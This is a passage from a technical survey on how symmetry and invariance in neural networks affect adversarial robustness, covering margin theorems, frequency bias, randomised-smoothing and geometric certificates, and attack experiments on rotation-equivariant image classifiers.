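The prediction is z·x/‖x‖², a linear classifier that has the best possible distance of 1 for the dots. For a convolutional network that averages over all positions at the end, the kernel is the average of k over all pairs of small patches from z and x. The same cancellation leaves a multiple of (Σzᵢ)(Σxᵢ), so the prediction depends only on the sign of the pixel sum of z, and the distance is 1/√d.

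A two-layer ReLU network without biases is linear if it gives opposite outputs at z and −z for every z, because max(0, t) − max(0, −t) = t. Training on x and −x with opposite labels produces such a network, so both networks become linear. The theorem therefore depends heavily on its setting, and it also excludes images whose pixels sum to zero. But trained networks of ordinary width behaved as the theorem predicts on the dots. The average distance to an adversarial example was about 1 for the fully connected network and about 1/√d for the convolutional one.

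### Linearity causes most of the loss

If the training data contain every shift of each dot, the DC theorem implies that the unrestricted linear classifier's best distance is also 1/√d, the same as the invariant classifier's. Invariance therefore doesn't reduce a linear classifier's robustness on this larger dataset.

The images themselves remain far apart. A white dot and a black dot are 2 apart at the same position and √2 apart at different positions. A nonlinear classifier can use this distance and still be invariant. For example, it can add the largest and smallest pixel values, which gives 1 for a white dot and −1 for a black one, and predict the class from the sign of the sum. The smallest perturbation that moves the white dot to the decision boundary lowers the dot and one other pixel by ½ each, so its length is 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 for any d. This is half the distance between the two orbits,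 so no invariant classifier can guarantee a larger margin for both images.

In this example, shift invariance alone reduces the distance from 1 to 0.71. Combining invariance with linearity reduces it to 0.036. A small convolutional network can compute the better classifier by taking maxima over all positions, but the theorem shows that training doesn't always find such a solution.

Synthetic data also show that the cost depends on more than the invariance. Singla and colleagues trained both kinds of network on signals of 2,000 values, with n signals per class, and measured the average ℓ₂ distance to an adversarial example:

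| Signals | Network | n = 50 | n = 100 | n = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random orthogonal | Fully connected | 0.113 | 0.083 | 0.060 |
| Random orthogonal | Convolutional | 0.033 | 0.029 | 0.024 |
| Waves | Fully connected | 0.129 | 0.126 | 0.103 |
| Waves | Convolutional | 0.272 | 0.251 | 0.326 |

The shifts of a single random signal span all 2,000 dimensions. A shifted wave is a combination of the sine and cosine of the same frequency, so shifting adds no new dimensions. On the wave data, the invariant network was more robust. The DC theorem can't explain this result because every wave in the data sums to zero, so no shift-invariant linear classifier can separate the classes. The convolutional network must have used nonlinear features.

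In a third dataset, all signals in a class shared a component of adjustable size, which widens the margin. With 50 signals per class, the fully connected network's distance rose from 0.106 without this component to 0.181 with the largest one. With the largest component, quadrupling the number of signals lowered the distance only to 0.170. Singla and colleagues tentatively conclude that invariance reduces robustness when it shrinks the linear margin, and that dimension matters mainly through its effect on the margin.

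### Shift invariance and robustness on real images

On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, fully connected networks were more robust than fully shift-invariant ones of similar accuracy. The best-controlled test varied the invariance of a single network design with 1,000 filters, each as large as the MNIST image. Without padding, each filter fits over the image in only one position, so the network is fully connected. With 28 pixels of circular padding, each filter is applied at every shift. Adding this padding raised the share of random shifts that left the prediction unchanged from 18% to 98%, and robustness fell.

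The comparisons between standard architectures are weaker evidence. On CIFAR-10, AlexNet gave consistent predictions under shifts 35% of the time, compared with more than 75% for several ResNets. AlexNet was less accurate on unaltered images, but its accuracy fell more slowly as the attack grew stronger. The architectures also differ in depth and many other ways. The attack on the smaller datasets was PGD with ten steps and one random start, which is weaker than AutoAttack and could overstate the robustness of some networks more than others.

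Rotation invariance shows a similar effect. Singla and colleagues cite experiments by Kamath, Deshpande and Subrahmanyam in which more rotation-invariant networks were less robust. *Feature-level analysis and adversarial transfer in rotationally equivariant quantum machine learning* (2026) reports that suppressing the Fourier mode m = 0 substantially improved a rotation-equivariant classifier's robustness under adversarial training. That mode is the rotational counterpart of the DC component, so relying on it may cause a similar weakness.

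### The cost in gradient length

A geometric argument from 2026 makes it possible to estimate the cost for other groups. Xie, He and Fang (2026), in *TaFD*, assume that the gradient g must have a certain minimum component along a direction u that distinguishes the classes: g·u ≥ C. In the ℓ₂ norm, the shortest such gradient has length C/‖u‖. If g must also be perpendicular to a subspace V of directions that the network should ignore, the minimum becomes

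C / dist(u, V),

where dist(u, V) is the distance from u to the nearest point of V. A longer gradient means that a small perturbation can change the loss more. Only if u is already perpendicular to V does the invariance cost nothing.

Xie and colleagues state the result for colour changes, but their proof works for any subspace. In the dot example, a shift-invariant linear function ignores every pattern whose pixels sum to zero. These patterns form a subspace of d − 1 dimensions, and the dot lies at distance 1/√d from it. The gradient must therefore be √d times as long, or 28 times for d = 784, which matches the loss of margin.

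A nonlinear network that is invariant to small shifts, rotations, scalings and shears has to ignore only the six directions per image counted in the previous section. If u were a random direction among the 3,072 of a CIFAR-10 image, removing six directions would typically lengthen the gradient by only about 0.1%. Invariance greatly reduces robustness when the difference between the classes lies largely along the directions the network has to ignore. The argument is first-order, so it doesn't cover large transformations, and it assumes that adding the invariance doesn't change u or C.

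Joint training on CIFAR-100 shows a conflict between robustness to colour changes and robustness to pixel noise. One earlier defence reached 25.5% accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack but 2.9% under a colour attack, and another reached 4.7% and 30.3%. Xie and colleagues' defence, which sends images to different filters according to the frequencies of the suspected attack, reached 13.6% and 37.4%. These networks learned to resist colour changes only approximately, so the figures are consistent with the theorem but don't test it directly.

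### When small noise and small shifts conflict

Nonlinear classifiers can avoid most of the loss in the dot example, but Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, construct data on which no classifier can avoid it. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature x₀ has mean y and standard deviation 1/α. The other d features are weak, with mean yη and standard deviation 1, where η = α/√d. For α = 2 and d = 200, η is about 0.14, so a single weak feature predicts the label poorly, but the sum of all 200 predicts it well.

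The first attacker can change every feature by up to 2η. This is enough to move the mean of each weak feature from yη to −yη, so the weak features together indicate the wrong class. The attack hardly affects the strong feature x₀, and a classifier that uses only x₀ has an error rate below 10%.

The second attacker can rotate and shift the input slightly. Tramèr and Boneh model this as moving x₀ to one of N positions on a grid of features. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give N = 49. A classifier that ignores these positions and adds up the remaining features also has an error rate below 10%.

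No classifier does well against both. By the theorem, the average of any classifier's two error rates is at least ½ − O(1/√N), while guessing gives ½. For N = 49, the minimum average is about 42.5% by numerical estimate.

The proof relies on the fact that x₀ is useful only because its position is known. Its value is usually near +1 or −1, and many weak features happen to have similar values. Swapping x₀ with a random one of the N features therefore makes the input almost indistinguishable from one with only weak features. The attacker can then move a weak feature with a suitable value into x₀'s original position, so that the strong feature appears to indicate the opposite class.

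After the spatial attack, an input of class +1 has a strong feature that indicates −1 and weak features that indicate +1. An input of class −1 looks the same after the noise attack. A classifier has to give both inputs the same label, so it gets one of them wrong.

Unlike images, this model has no landmarks, because its weak features all have the same distribution. Shifting a real image moves the whole picture, so an eye, for example, stays in the same place relative to the nose. A network can therefore find an informative detail after a shift without knowing its absolute position. It can also find a detail that is recognisable anywhere, such as the dot on a plain background in the dot example. Tramèr and Boneh point out that their distribution is much simpler than real data.

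In experiments on images, they found a much milder trade-off. They trained a network on whichever attack was worse for each training image, either noise or a rotation of up to 30 degrees with a shift of up to three pixels. Against an attacker who could choose either attack, it classified 83.8% of MNIST images and 65.7% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Networks trained only against noise reached 91.4% and 71.0% against noise alone, about eight and five percentage points higher. Averaged over the two attacks, the jointly trained network's error was 12.4% on MNIST and 27.6% on CIFAR-10, far below the 42.5% in the theoretical model.

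Training against noise alone did not protect the networks against spatial attacks. They withstood both attacks on only 0.2% of MNIST images and 8.7% of CIFAR-10 images. A combined attack, which used part of the noise limit and part of the spatial limit, reduced the jointly trained network's accuracy to 62.6% on MNIST and 56.0% on CIFAR-10.

Designers can get spatial robustness from the architecture instead of training. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) tested two nearly shift-invariant transformers on worst-case image shifts. The shifts went up to six pixels in whole-pixel steps or up to three in half-pixel steps. The two models' accuracy fell by about 2% and less than 1% in relative terms, while the ordinary versions lost 25% and 14%. The test used no pixel noise, so it doesn't measure whether the invariance reduced norm-bounded robustness.

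### Small filters and high-frequency perturbations

Convolution may also affect which perturbations succeed. In *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*, Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020) argue that convolution's shift symmetry and small filters together make networks sensitive to fine patterns. In the Fourier transform of an image, low frequencies describe gradual changes in brightness, and high frequencies describe changes from one pixel to the next.

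A convolution multiplies each wave by a number and never mixes waves of different frequencies. So when many different weights fit the data, training a deep linear network with image-sized convolutional filters favours solutions that use few frequencies, as Gunasekar and colleagues showed. A fully connected linear network has no such preference. Real networks use small filters, and by the uncertainty principle of Fourier analysis, a filter confined to a few pixels can't be confined to a few frequencies. Ortega Caro and colleagues conclude that small filters push the learned features, and with them the adversarial perturbations, towards high frequencies.

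The uncertainty principle alone doesn't imply this last step. It only guarantees that a small filter's response is spread over many frequencies, and such a filter can still favour low ones. For example, the two-pixel filter (1, 1) completely removes the fastest alternation between neighbouring pixels. Experiments are needed to determine which frequencies a network comes to rely on.

The most informative experiment separates the effect of small filters from that of shift symmetry. A locally connected network has small filters but learns a separate filter at each position, so it isn't shift-equivariant. On CIFAR-10, its adversarial perturbations had less energy at high frequencies than those of a convolutional network with filters of the same size, especially when the networks were deep. Small filters without shared weights were therefore not enough to produce the effect.

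In a second experiment, every training and test image contained a hidden pattern that revealed the image's class. When the pattern had only low frequencies, every linear network tested used it to reach nearly 100% accuracy. When it had only high frequencies, a network with three hidden layers of small shared filters reached 98.5%. The locally connected version reached 54.7%, while the fully connected network and the one with image-sized filters stayed at about 41%, roughly their accuracy without the pattern.

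Vision transformers fit the same explanation. Their adversarial perturbations had lower frequencies than those of a ResNet-18 with similar accuracy. Using a separate patch embedding for each patch, which removes one of the last shared filters, lowered the frequencies further.

None of these changes made the networks robust. PGD succeeded on at least 99.7% of CIFAR-10 images for every architecture, so the filters changed what the perturbations looked like but did not eliminate them. This effect was absent on MNIST, where high frequencies carry little useful information.

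Work on other defences supports this limit. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) also finds that perturbations of ordinarily trained networks concentrate at high frequencies. But it warns that removing those frequencies from the input doesn't make a network robust, because an attacker can search for perturbations at low frequencies. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) concludes that adversarial examples are neither a high-frequency nor a low-frequency phenomenon. According to the review of earlier work in *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024), the findings still conflict.

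### When the data share the symmetry

The previous section proved that averaging a function over a group never raises its adversarial risk if the data and the perturbation set share the symmetry and the loss is convex. The results here are consistent with that theorem. In the two-image dot example and in Tramèr and Boneh's model, the informative feature has a fixed position, so the data lack the symmetry. If the position of x₀ varied in the data, the classifier that looks only at x₀ would fail even without an attack. The theorem guarantees only that a good invariant solution exists, so it doesn't rule out a high-frequency bias in the solution that training finds.

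For linear networks, a stronger result also covers training. In *On the Implicit Bias of Linear Equivariant Steerable Networks*, Chen and Zhu (2023) compare an invariant network with a fully connected one. They assume a finite group that preserves lengths, data that an invariant linear classifier can separate, and training that continues indefinitely in very small steps. Under these assumptions, the invariant network trained on the original data converges to the same classifier as the fully connected network trained on all transformed copies. On those copies, the invariant network's margin is never smaller than that of a fully connected network trained only on the originals.

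For the dots, the fully connected network trained on one position has margin 1 there, but its score for a dot anywhere else is 0. Its smallest margin over all positions is therefore 0, while the invariant network's is 1/√d. The drop in margin from 1 to 1/√d comes from classifying dots at every position, and an unrestricted linear classifier that did the same would have the same drop.

This holds only if the group preserves lengths. Chen and Zhu give an example with a transformation that swaps (1, 2) and (−1, 4), two points in the same class. An invariant linear classifier must weight both coordinates equally, which puts both points at distance 3/√2 ≈ 2.12 from the boundary. An unrestricted classifier with weights in the ratio 1 to 2 puts the nearer point at distance √5 ≈ 2.24. Here invariance slightly reduces robustness even though the data share the symmetry.

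Circular shifts preserve lengths, but MNIST isn't symmetric under them, because its digits are centred and a large shift cuts a digit in two at the edge of the image. The padding experiment therefore measured how much robustness is lost to an invariance that the task didn't require. Singla and colleagues suggest removing such invariances to improve robustness, whereas Wang and colleagues recommend building in symmetries that the data do have. A designer who knows which symmetries the data have can follow both recommendations.

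## Guarantees of robustness that take symmetry into account

A certificate is a proof that a prediction stays the same for every perturbation in a stated set. Certificates give a lower bound on a network's robust accuracy, whereas attacks give only an upper bound. If a task has symmetries and the network shares them, one certificate can cover many more inputs.

### Distance after the best alignment

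Most certificates cover all inputs within some ℓ₂ or ℓ∞ distance of x. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann, 2023) argues that such distances misjudge similarity when the task has symmetries. For example, renumbering the nodes of a three-node graph with edges 1–2 and 1–3 can turn it into one with edges 1–2 and 2–3. Comparing the edges shows one deletion and one insertion, even though both graphs are the same path.

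They therefore measure distance after aligning the inputs as well as the group allows:

d̂(x, x′) = min over g of d(x, gx′),

where d is the ordinary distance. They call d̂ the action-induced distance. If d is Euclidean, it equals the orbit distance from the section on equivariance theorems.

The formula follows from three requirements. Transforming x′ by a group element must not change d̂, d̂ must never exceed d, and d̂ must be the largest function with these two properties. Any function γ with the two properties satisfies γ(x, x′) = γ(x, gx′) ≤ d(x, gx′) for every g, so it can't exceed the minimum of d(x, gx′) over g. This minimum has both properties, so it is the largest such function.

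For point clouds, if the group contains all reorderings, rotations and translations, d̂ is the registration distance, which is the distance left after matching the points and applying the best rigid motion. For graphs and the group of renumberings, d̂ is the graph edit distance, the smallest number of edges to insert or delete to make the graphs the same up to numbering. This distance is zero for the two paths above.

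Comparing outputs requires similar care. If a network predicts a path from drone footage, the predicted path should rotate when the image does. Schuchardt and colleagues therefore undo g before comparing. With D as the output distance, a prediction f(x) is equivariant-robust if

D(f(x), g⁻¹f(gx′)) ≤ δ for every g and every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε.

For a classifier, g leaves the label unchanged, D is 0 for equal labels and 1 otherwise, and δ is 0. If the group contains only the identity, the guarantee is ordinary robustness. If ε = 0, the guarantee limits how far f is from equivariance at x. Also choosing the best alignment for the outputs would be too lenient, because a network that rotated its predictions arbitrarily would pass.

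### One proof for all transformed copies

Checking the definition seems hard because the attacker chooses both g and x′. For graphs, even deciding whether the edit distance is below a given limit is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves this problem efficiently in general.

Proposition 2 of the same paper avoids this difficulty if f has the symmetries of the task. In that case

g⁻¹f(gx′) = g⁻¹g f(x′) = f(x′),

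so g drops out of the definition and only the ordinary condition D(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ δ remains. An ordinary certificate with radius ε therefore also covers every transformed copy gx′ of every input x′ within that radius. If a graph network doesn't depend on the numbering of the nodes, a proof about edge changes in one fixed numbering is also a proof about edit distance, and nobody has to compute an edit distance.

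Symmetry enlarges the certified set, but another method has to supply the ordinary certificate, whose radius can be tiny. For the rotation-invariant classifier sign(sin(K|x|²)) from the section on equivariance theorems, with K = 1,000, a certificate at an input of length 1 extends to all rotated copies with the same radius, which is at most about 0.0008. The same holds for CLEVER scores, which are estimates of the safe radius that Wang and colleagues present as certificates for equivariant networks.

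### Randomised smoothing

Some certification methods analyse a network's weights, but they exist only for certain architectures. Schuchardt and colleagues knew of none for rotation-equivariant networks. Randomised smoothing works with any classifier h because it uses only h's outputs. It makes many copies of the input, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value, and runs h on each copy. The smoothed classifier f returns the most frequent class.

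Suppose h returns class A with probability p > ½ on noisy copies of x. Jeremy Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that f then returns A for every perturbation of x with ℓ₂ length below

r = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, r is about 0.64.

This is because, among all classifiers with the same p at x, the one that a perturbation δ affects most has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to δ. The noise crosses this boundary with probability 1 − p, so the boundary is at distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. Until the perturbed input reaches the boundary, more than half of its noisy copies still fall on class A's side.

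In practice, one has to estimate p from samples. If h returns A on all of 10,000 noisy copies, one can conclude with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.9993. This gives a radius of 3.2σ, the largest that 10,000 samples can certify at that confidence. A larger σ raises this limit but makes h less accurate on the noisy copies. The guarantee applies to f, takes thousands of runs of h for each prediction, and has a small probability of being wrong.

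### When smoothing preserves a symmetry

Proposition 2 requires f to have the task's symmetries, which f doesn't automatically inherit from h. Schuchardt and colleagues give two conditions that are together sufficient. f inherits the symmetries if the noisy copies of gx have the same distribution as g applied to the noisy copies of x, and if the rule that combines the outputs is equivariant.

Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction meets the condition on the copies for rotations, reflections, translations and reorderings. If g is a rotation and a is the noise, then a and ga have the same distribution, so gx + a is distributed like gx + ga = g(x + a). An invariant h therefore returns each class as often around gx as around x. This argument fails for changes of brightness, since doubling the pixel values of an image doesn't double the noise. Smoothing can therefore remove a network's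 invariance to overall brightness.

Majority voting meets the condition on the outputs for any classifier whose labels should stay the same. Vectors such as forces are harder to combine. One common rule takes the median of each coordinate, but this median does not always rotate with the vectors. For example, the median of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0) is (0, 0), which stays the same under rotation. Rotating the three vectors by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), (−0.71, 0.71) and (0, 0), whose median is (0, 0.71). The average rotates correctly, but its certificate requires known limits on the outputs. Centre smoothing returns the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the outputs. This ball moves with the outputs under any transformation that preserves distances.

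### Point clouds, molecules and graphs

Schuchardt and colleagues tested the approach on ModelNet40, a collection of 3D models of objects in 40 categories, which they represent as point clouds. They smoothed two networks, PointNet and DGCNN, with σ = 0.2. Both stayed above 80% accuracy, and DGCNN had clearly higher certified accuracy, which is the share of inputs with a correct and provably robust prediction. At σ = 0.25, accuracy on unaltered clouds was 75.5% for PointNet and 79.9% for DGCNN, and DGCNN's certified accuracy was up to 6.3 percentage points higher. Both networks ignore the order of the points, so this invariance can't explain the difference.

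The certificates covered distances of up to 0.8, measured after the best matching of points. 3DVerifier, a method that analyses PointNet's weights, proves robustness to perturbations of 0.959 on average. Its certificates also cover reordered clouds by Proposition 2, although its designers did not build it for that.

Force prediction has continuous symmetries. If a molecule rotates, the forces on its atoms must rotate with it. Schuchardt and colleagues applied centre smoothing with σ = 1 femtometre to DimeNet++, an equivariant network, on the eight molecules of the MD17 dataset. The average test errors ranged from 0.19 to 0.74 kcal/mol/Å. For perturbations of up to 2 femtometres, the average certified limits on the change in the predicted forces were 2 to 13 times smaller than these errors.

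Two femtometres is a fifty-thousandth of an ångström, while a carbon–hydrogen bond is about 1.1 ångströms long. Schuchardt and colleagues are concerned with measurement errors and errors from earlier simulation steps, not attackers. They also tested noise of 10 and 100 femtometres, and both the largest certifiable perturbation and the limit on the forces grew roughly in proportion to σ. At that rate, a hundred times more noise would raise the limits on the forces from well below the test errors to 8 to 50 times those errors.

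Results for two other equivariant networks, SphereNet and SchNet, also show that symmetry determines little about robustness. SphereNet was more accurate, with test errors of 0.45 to 1.4 kcal/mol/Å against SchNet's 0.51 to 1.89, but its certified limits ranged from 0.35 to 1.61, whereas SchNet's ranged from 0.04 to 0.12.

For graphs, Schuchardt and colleagues generalised earlier certificates so that insertions and deletions can count differently towards the total budget for changes. They tested this on Citeseer, a network of scientific papers that each have a list of binary attributes. With a budget of 25, counting each inserted attribute as 4 instead of 1 raised the certified accuracy from 6.6% to 23.4%. Counting deletions more heavily had no noticeable effect, which suggests that insertions are the more dangerous change here.

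### Whether invariance can prove more

Proposition 2 extends a finished certificate along orbits. One could also use the invariance earlier, when calculating the radius. Smoothing assumes the worst classifier consistent with the observed p, but if h is known to be invariant, it may be possible to rule that classifier out. Schuchardt and Günnemann (2022) calculated the best guarantee that follows from p and the invariance together in *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates*.

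For translations of a point cloud, this best guarantee is the same as the extended certificate. Suppose two points on a line move by 0.5 and 0.7. The perturbation has length 0.86, which exceeds the radius of 0.64 in the example above. Subtracting the average movement of 0.6 leaves −0.1 and 0.1, with length 0.14, which is within the radius, so the prediction is safe. No stronger guarantee is possible, because the worst classifier for the remaining perturbation has a flat boundary that is invariant to translations.

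For rotations, that flat boundary isn't invariant, so knowing the invariance rules out the worst case and gives a strictly better guarantee. The gain can be large for clouds that are small compared with the noise. With σ = 0.5, p = 0.8 and a cloud of norm 0.01, the certificate against rescaling the cloud grows from 0.4 to 0.73. But real clouds are much larger, with an average norm of 10.67 for MNIST digits and 19.17 for ModelNet40, and σ had to be small compared with these values to keep accuracy above 50%.

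Schuchardt and Günnemann tested this by adding a random perturbation of length 0.1 to each cloud and then rotating it by up to 10 degrees, with σ = 0.1. The ordinary certificate failed on almost all clouds at 2 degrees. On MNIST, a 2-degree rotation moves a cloud of norm 10.67 by 0.37, while the certificate's radius can't exceed 0.32 with 10,000 samples. The share of clouds covered by the extended certificate hardly changed with the angle. There were no clouds that only the best possible certificate could certify, so in practice the benefit of invariance came almost entirely from undoing the rotation.

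### Ranges of rotation and interpolation

These certificates require a network that is exactly invariant to the whole group. Many image tasks tolerate only a limited range of rotations, such as 30 degrees either way for handwritten digits. Such a range isn't a group, because two rotations by 20 degrees add up to 40, which is outside the range. An ordinary image classifier also isn't exactly invariant to rotation, but one can still try to prove that its prediction stays the same throughout the range.

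*Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) adds noise to the rotation angle instead of to the pixels. If rotations combine exactly, rotating the image by γ shifts all the random angles by γ. The formula for r then applies with degrees in place of pixel values.

Rotations of a pixel grid don't combine exactly, because most rotated points fall between pixels and software has to interpolate. The same problem occurs when a row of pixels is shifted. Moving 0 0 1 0 0 to the right by half a pixel gives 0 0 ½ ½ 0 under linear interpolation. A second half-pixel shift gives 0 0 ¼ ½ ¼, but a single shift by a whole pixel gives 0 0 0 1 0. Moving the blurred row back by half a pixel doesn't restore the original either, so the transformations no longer act as a group.

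Interpolation also weakens the guarantee a certificate provides. For pixel noise, a certificate at the image a user receives also covers the unaltered original if the original lies within the certified radius. This reasoning fails for rotations because rotating the received image back gives a blurred version of the original. Fischer and colleagues handle this with a second smoothing step. They bound the ℓ₂ size of the interpolation error and add pixel noise to make the inner classifier robust to errors of that size. They certified rotations of up to 30 degrees for 50% of inputs on Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with fewer and broader classes.

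*TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) sorts transformations by whether they combine exactly, meaning that applying two in a row always equals applying a single one of the same kind. Gaussian blur qualifies, because blurring with squared radius α and then β is the same as blurring once with α + β. Blurs don't form a group, because no blur undoes another, but smoothing over the blur radius only requires that they combine. Li and colleagues also count shifts with reflected edges as combining exactly, which is wrong because shifting the row 1 2 3 one place to the right and back loses the 3. Their argument holds for circular shifts.

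For rotation and scaling, they avoid combining transformations. They rotate the image by many closely spaced angles and use ordinary pixel smoothing to certify a ball around each rotated image. Then they prove that every angle in between produces an image inside one of the balls. To do this, they compute the pixel differences at a finer set of angles and use a Lipschitz constant to bound the differences at the angles in between.

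On ImageNet, this certified 30.4% of test images for rotations of up to 30 degrees and 26.4% for scaling by up to 30%. Under the strongest attacks tried, the smoothed networks kept 37.8% accuracy for rotation and 36.4% for scaling, while undefended networks kept 37.0% and 49.8%. The smoothed networks therefore did about as well as the undefended ones against rotation and worse against scaling. However, their certified accuracy is a proven minimum, while an untried attack might lower the undefended networks' accuracy further.

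### Bounding every pixel

*Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunovic, Baader and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepG, which gives proofs without random sampling error. As the angle θ changes, each pixel value follows a curve. DeepG encloses this curve between two straight lines, and a verification program then bounds the network's outputs for all images whose pixel values lie between these lines.

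To find the lower line, DeepG samples some angles and fits a line that stays below the curve at all of them. The curve could still dip below the line between samples, so DeepG uses a Lipschitz constant to bound how far. Suppose the interval of angles is 1 degree wide, the curve is 0.02 above the line at the midpoint, and the gap changes by at most 0.1 per degree. The gap is then at least 0.02 − 0.5 · 0.1 = −0.03, so lowering the line by 0.03 makes it valid everywhere in the interval. Splitting the interval reduces this correction.

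Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, made the method practical for larger images. Their Super-DeepG replaces the optimisation solver with an explicit formula and handles all pixels in parallel on a graphics processor. For one MNIST setting, this cut the time per image from 210.72 to 0.40 seconds, a speed-up of 526 times, and the certified accuracy stayed at 98%. These are some of the rotation results:

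| Method | Images | Range | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | MNIST | ±50° | 97.4% |
| Cohen and colleagues | MNIST | ±30° | 98% |
| Li and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ±10° | 70.6% |
| Cohen and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ±10° | 65% |
| Li and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ±30° | 63.6% |
| Cohen and colleagues | TinyImageNet | ±5° | 18% |
| Li and colleagues | ImageNet | ±30° | 30.4% |

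The networks and test images differ between rows, so the rows can't be used to rank the methods. Li and colleagues trained their networks for smoothing and blacked out everything outside the central circle of each image, and their guarantees hold with high probability. Super-DeepG's guarantees are deterministic, and its TinyImageNet network had no special training for rotations.

A low certified accuracy can also come from a loose proof. Super-DeepG certified 65% of images on a CIFAR-10 network, taking 1.90 seconds per image. On the same network, FGV, a method with looser bounds, certified at most 23% and took 44.40 seconds per image to do so. On MNIST, splitting the range into intervals of 1 degree instead of 6 raised Super-DeepG's certified accuracy from 86% to 98%.

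The newest extension, *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel et al., 2026), bounds the pixel values as a camera turns or moves relative to a flat object such as a road sign. If the camera only turns, the matrix KRK⁻¹ maps the old image positions to the new ones, where R is the rotation and K describes the camera. These matrices form a group, since KR₁K⁻¹KR₂K⁻¹ = KR₁R₂K⁻¹, but the corresponding transformations of actual images do not, again because of interpolation. The mapping divides by a quantity that depends on the angle, so the Lipschitz bound is valid only where this quantity stays away from zero.

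The method ran up to 89% faster than an earlier one and gave bounds up to 7% tighter. Durand and colleagues report that networks from VNN-COMP, a competition for verification programs, are systematically vulnerable to changes of perspective, though some proofs may have failed because the bounds were loose.

None of these range certificates uses a symmetry of the network, but an exact symmetry could shorten the proof. On a square image, rotating by θ + 90 degrees gives exactly the same pixels as rotating by θ and then by 90 degrees, even with interpolation. If a network is exactly invariant to 90-degree rotations, a proof for angles from 0 to 90 degrees therefore covers every angle.

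### Unknown and inexact symmetries

Schuchardt and colleagues' definition requires knowing the task's symmetries in advance. If someone wrongly included half turns as a symmetry of digit recognition, the definition would treat a 6 and a 9 as nearly the same input. If the network were also invariant to half turns, a certificate for a correctly classified 6 would extend to 9s and so prove that the network misreads them as 6s.

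The network's symmetry must also be exact for Proposition 2. If it is only approximate, the triangle inequality gives a weaker result:

D(f(x), g⁻¹f(gx′)) ≤ D(f(x), f(x′)) + D(f(x′), g⁻¹f(gx′)).

An ordinary certificate bounds the first term on the right by δ. The other term is the equivariance error at x′, and if it never exceeds η, the prediction is equivariant-robust with tolerance δ + η. But the bound η has to hold for every g and every x′ within distance ε of x. An average error measured on test images isn't enough, because the attacker can choose an x′ where the error is larger. Schuchardt and colleagues leave certificates for almost-equivariant networks to future work. They also point out that networks without built-in equivariance, such as vision transformers, perform better on some tasks, so requiring exact symmetry can reduce accuracy.

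## Attack experiments on equivariant networks and symmetry-based defences

Researchers have mostly tested symmetric image classifiers by attacking them, which gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy. The results conflict. In a 2018 study, pixel noise fooled rotation-equivariant networks about as easily as ordinary ones. A 2025 study of similar networks reports 65% accuracy under PGD without adversarial training. Other defences use symmetry only at test time, by transforming or correcting each input before classifying it.

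### Small rotations and shifts

*Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo, 2018) compared three equivariant designs with ordinary networks of the same size. The G-CNN uses Cohen and Welling's group convolutions and is equivariant to quarter turns and reflections. The harmonic network (H-Net) builds its filters from circular waves, which makes it equivariant to rotations by any angle. The oriented response network (ORN) rotates its filters during convolution.

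The attacks rotated each image by up to 10 degrees in one-degree steps and shifted it by up to three pixels along each axis. A further attack, stAdv, uses gradients to find a slight local distortion that produces a chosen wrong class. These are the success rates on images that the network had classified correctly:

| Dataset | Network | Rotations | Shifts | Both | stAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
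| MNIST | Ordinary | 1.2% | 2.6% | 6.2% | 92.6% |
| MNIST | H-Net | 4.8% | 17.6% | 20.5% | 77.7% |
| MNIST | G-CNN | 0.9% | 1.4% | 3.4% | 80.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 77.9% | 88.8% | 88.4% | 83.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | G-CNN | 52.1% | 66.5% | 70.1% | 83.1% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 6.5% | 3.4% | 6.8% | not tested |
| ImageNet | ORN | 5.4% | 4.3% | 5.7% | not tested |

The rates for rotations and shifts are averages over all the transformations tried. Spatial robustness, as defined in the first section, depends on the worst transformation for each image, so these networks may be less robust than the averages suggest.

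The symmetry group built into each network did not predict how well it resisted rotations and shifts. The G-CNN resisted 10-degree rotations better than the ordinary network, even though its group doesn't include them, while the H-Net, which is designed for all such rotations, did worse. The G-CNN also resisted shifts better than the ordinary network, although both handle shifts by convolution. It was more accurate on unaltered images too, so part of its advantage may come from generally better features.

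The CIFAR-10 figures look wrong. On average, shifts of at most three pixels fooled the ordinary network 88.8% of the time, although its error on unaltered images was only 8.9%. Dumont and colleagues also found that the attack's success rate was below 20% on every bird image, and they concluded that the network had learned nearly invariant features only for birds. The same pattern would appear if the network classified almost every transformed image as a bird, because the attack would then succeed on the other nine classes, or about 90% of images. A difference in how the software prepared the transformed images could cause such misclassification. The success rate also hardly depended on the rotation angle (the correlation was 0.07), which fits this explanation better than a gradual loss of invariance.

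Dumont and colleagues then tried two attacks on pixel values, FGSM and DeepFool, which looks for a short perturbation that crosses the decision boundary. Both fooled the classifiers almost completely in nearly all cases, and equivariance gave no significant protection. This agrees with the earlier result that a network invariant to a finite group can still respond to small changes in any direction.

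### Training for larger rotations

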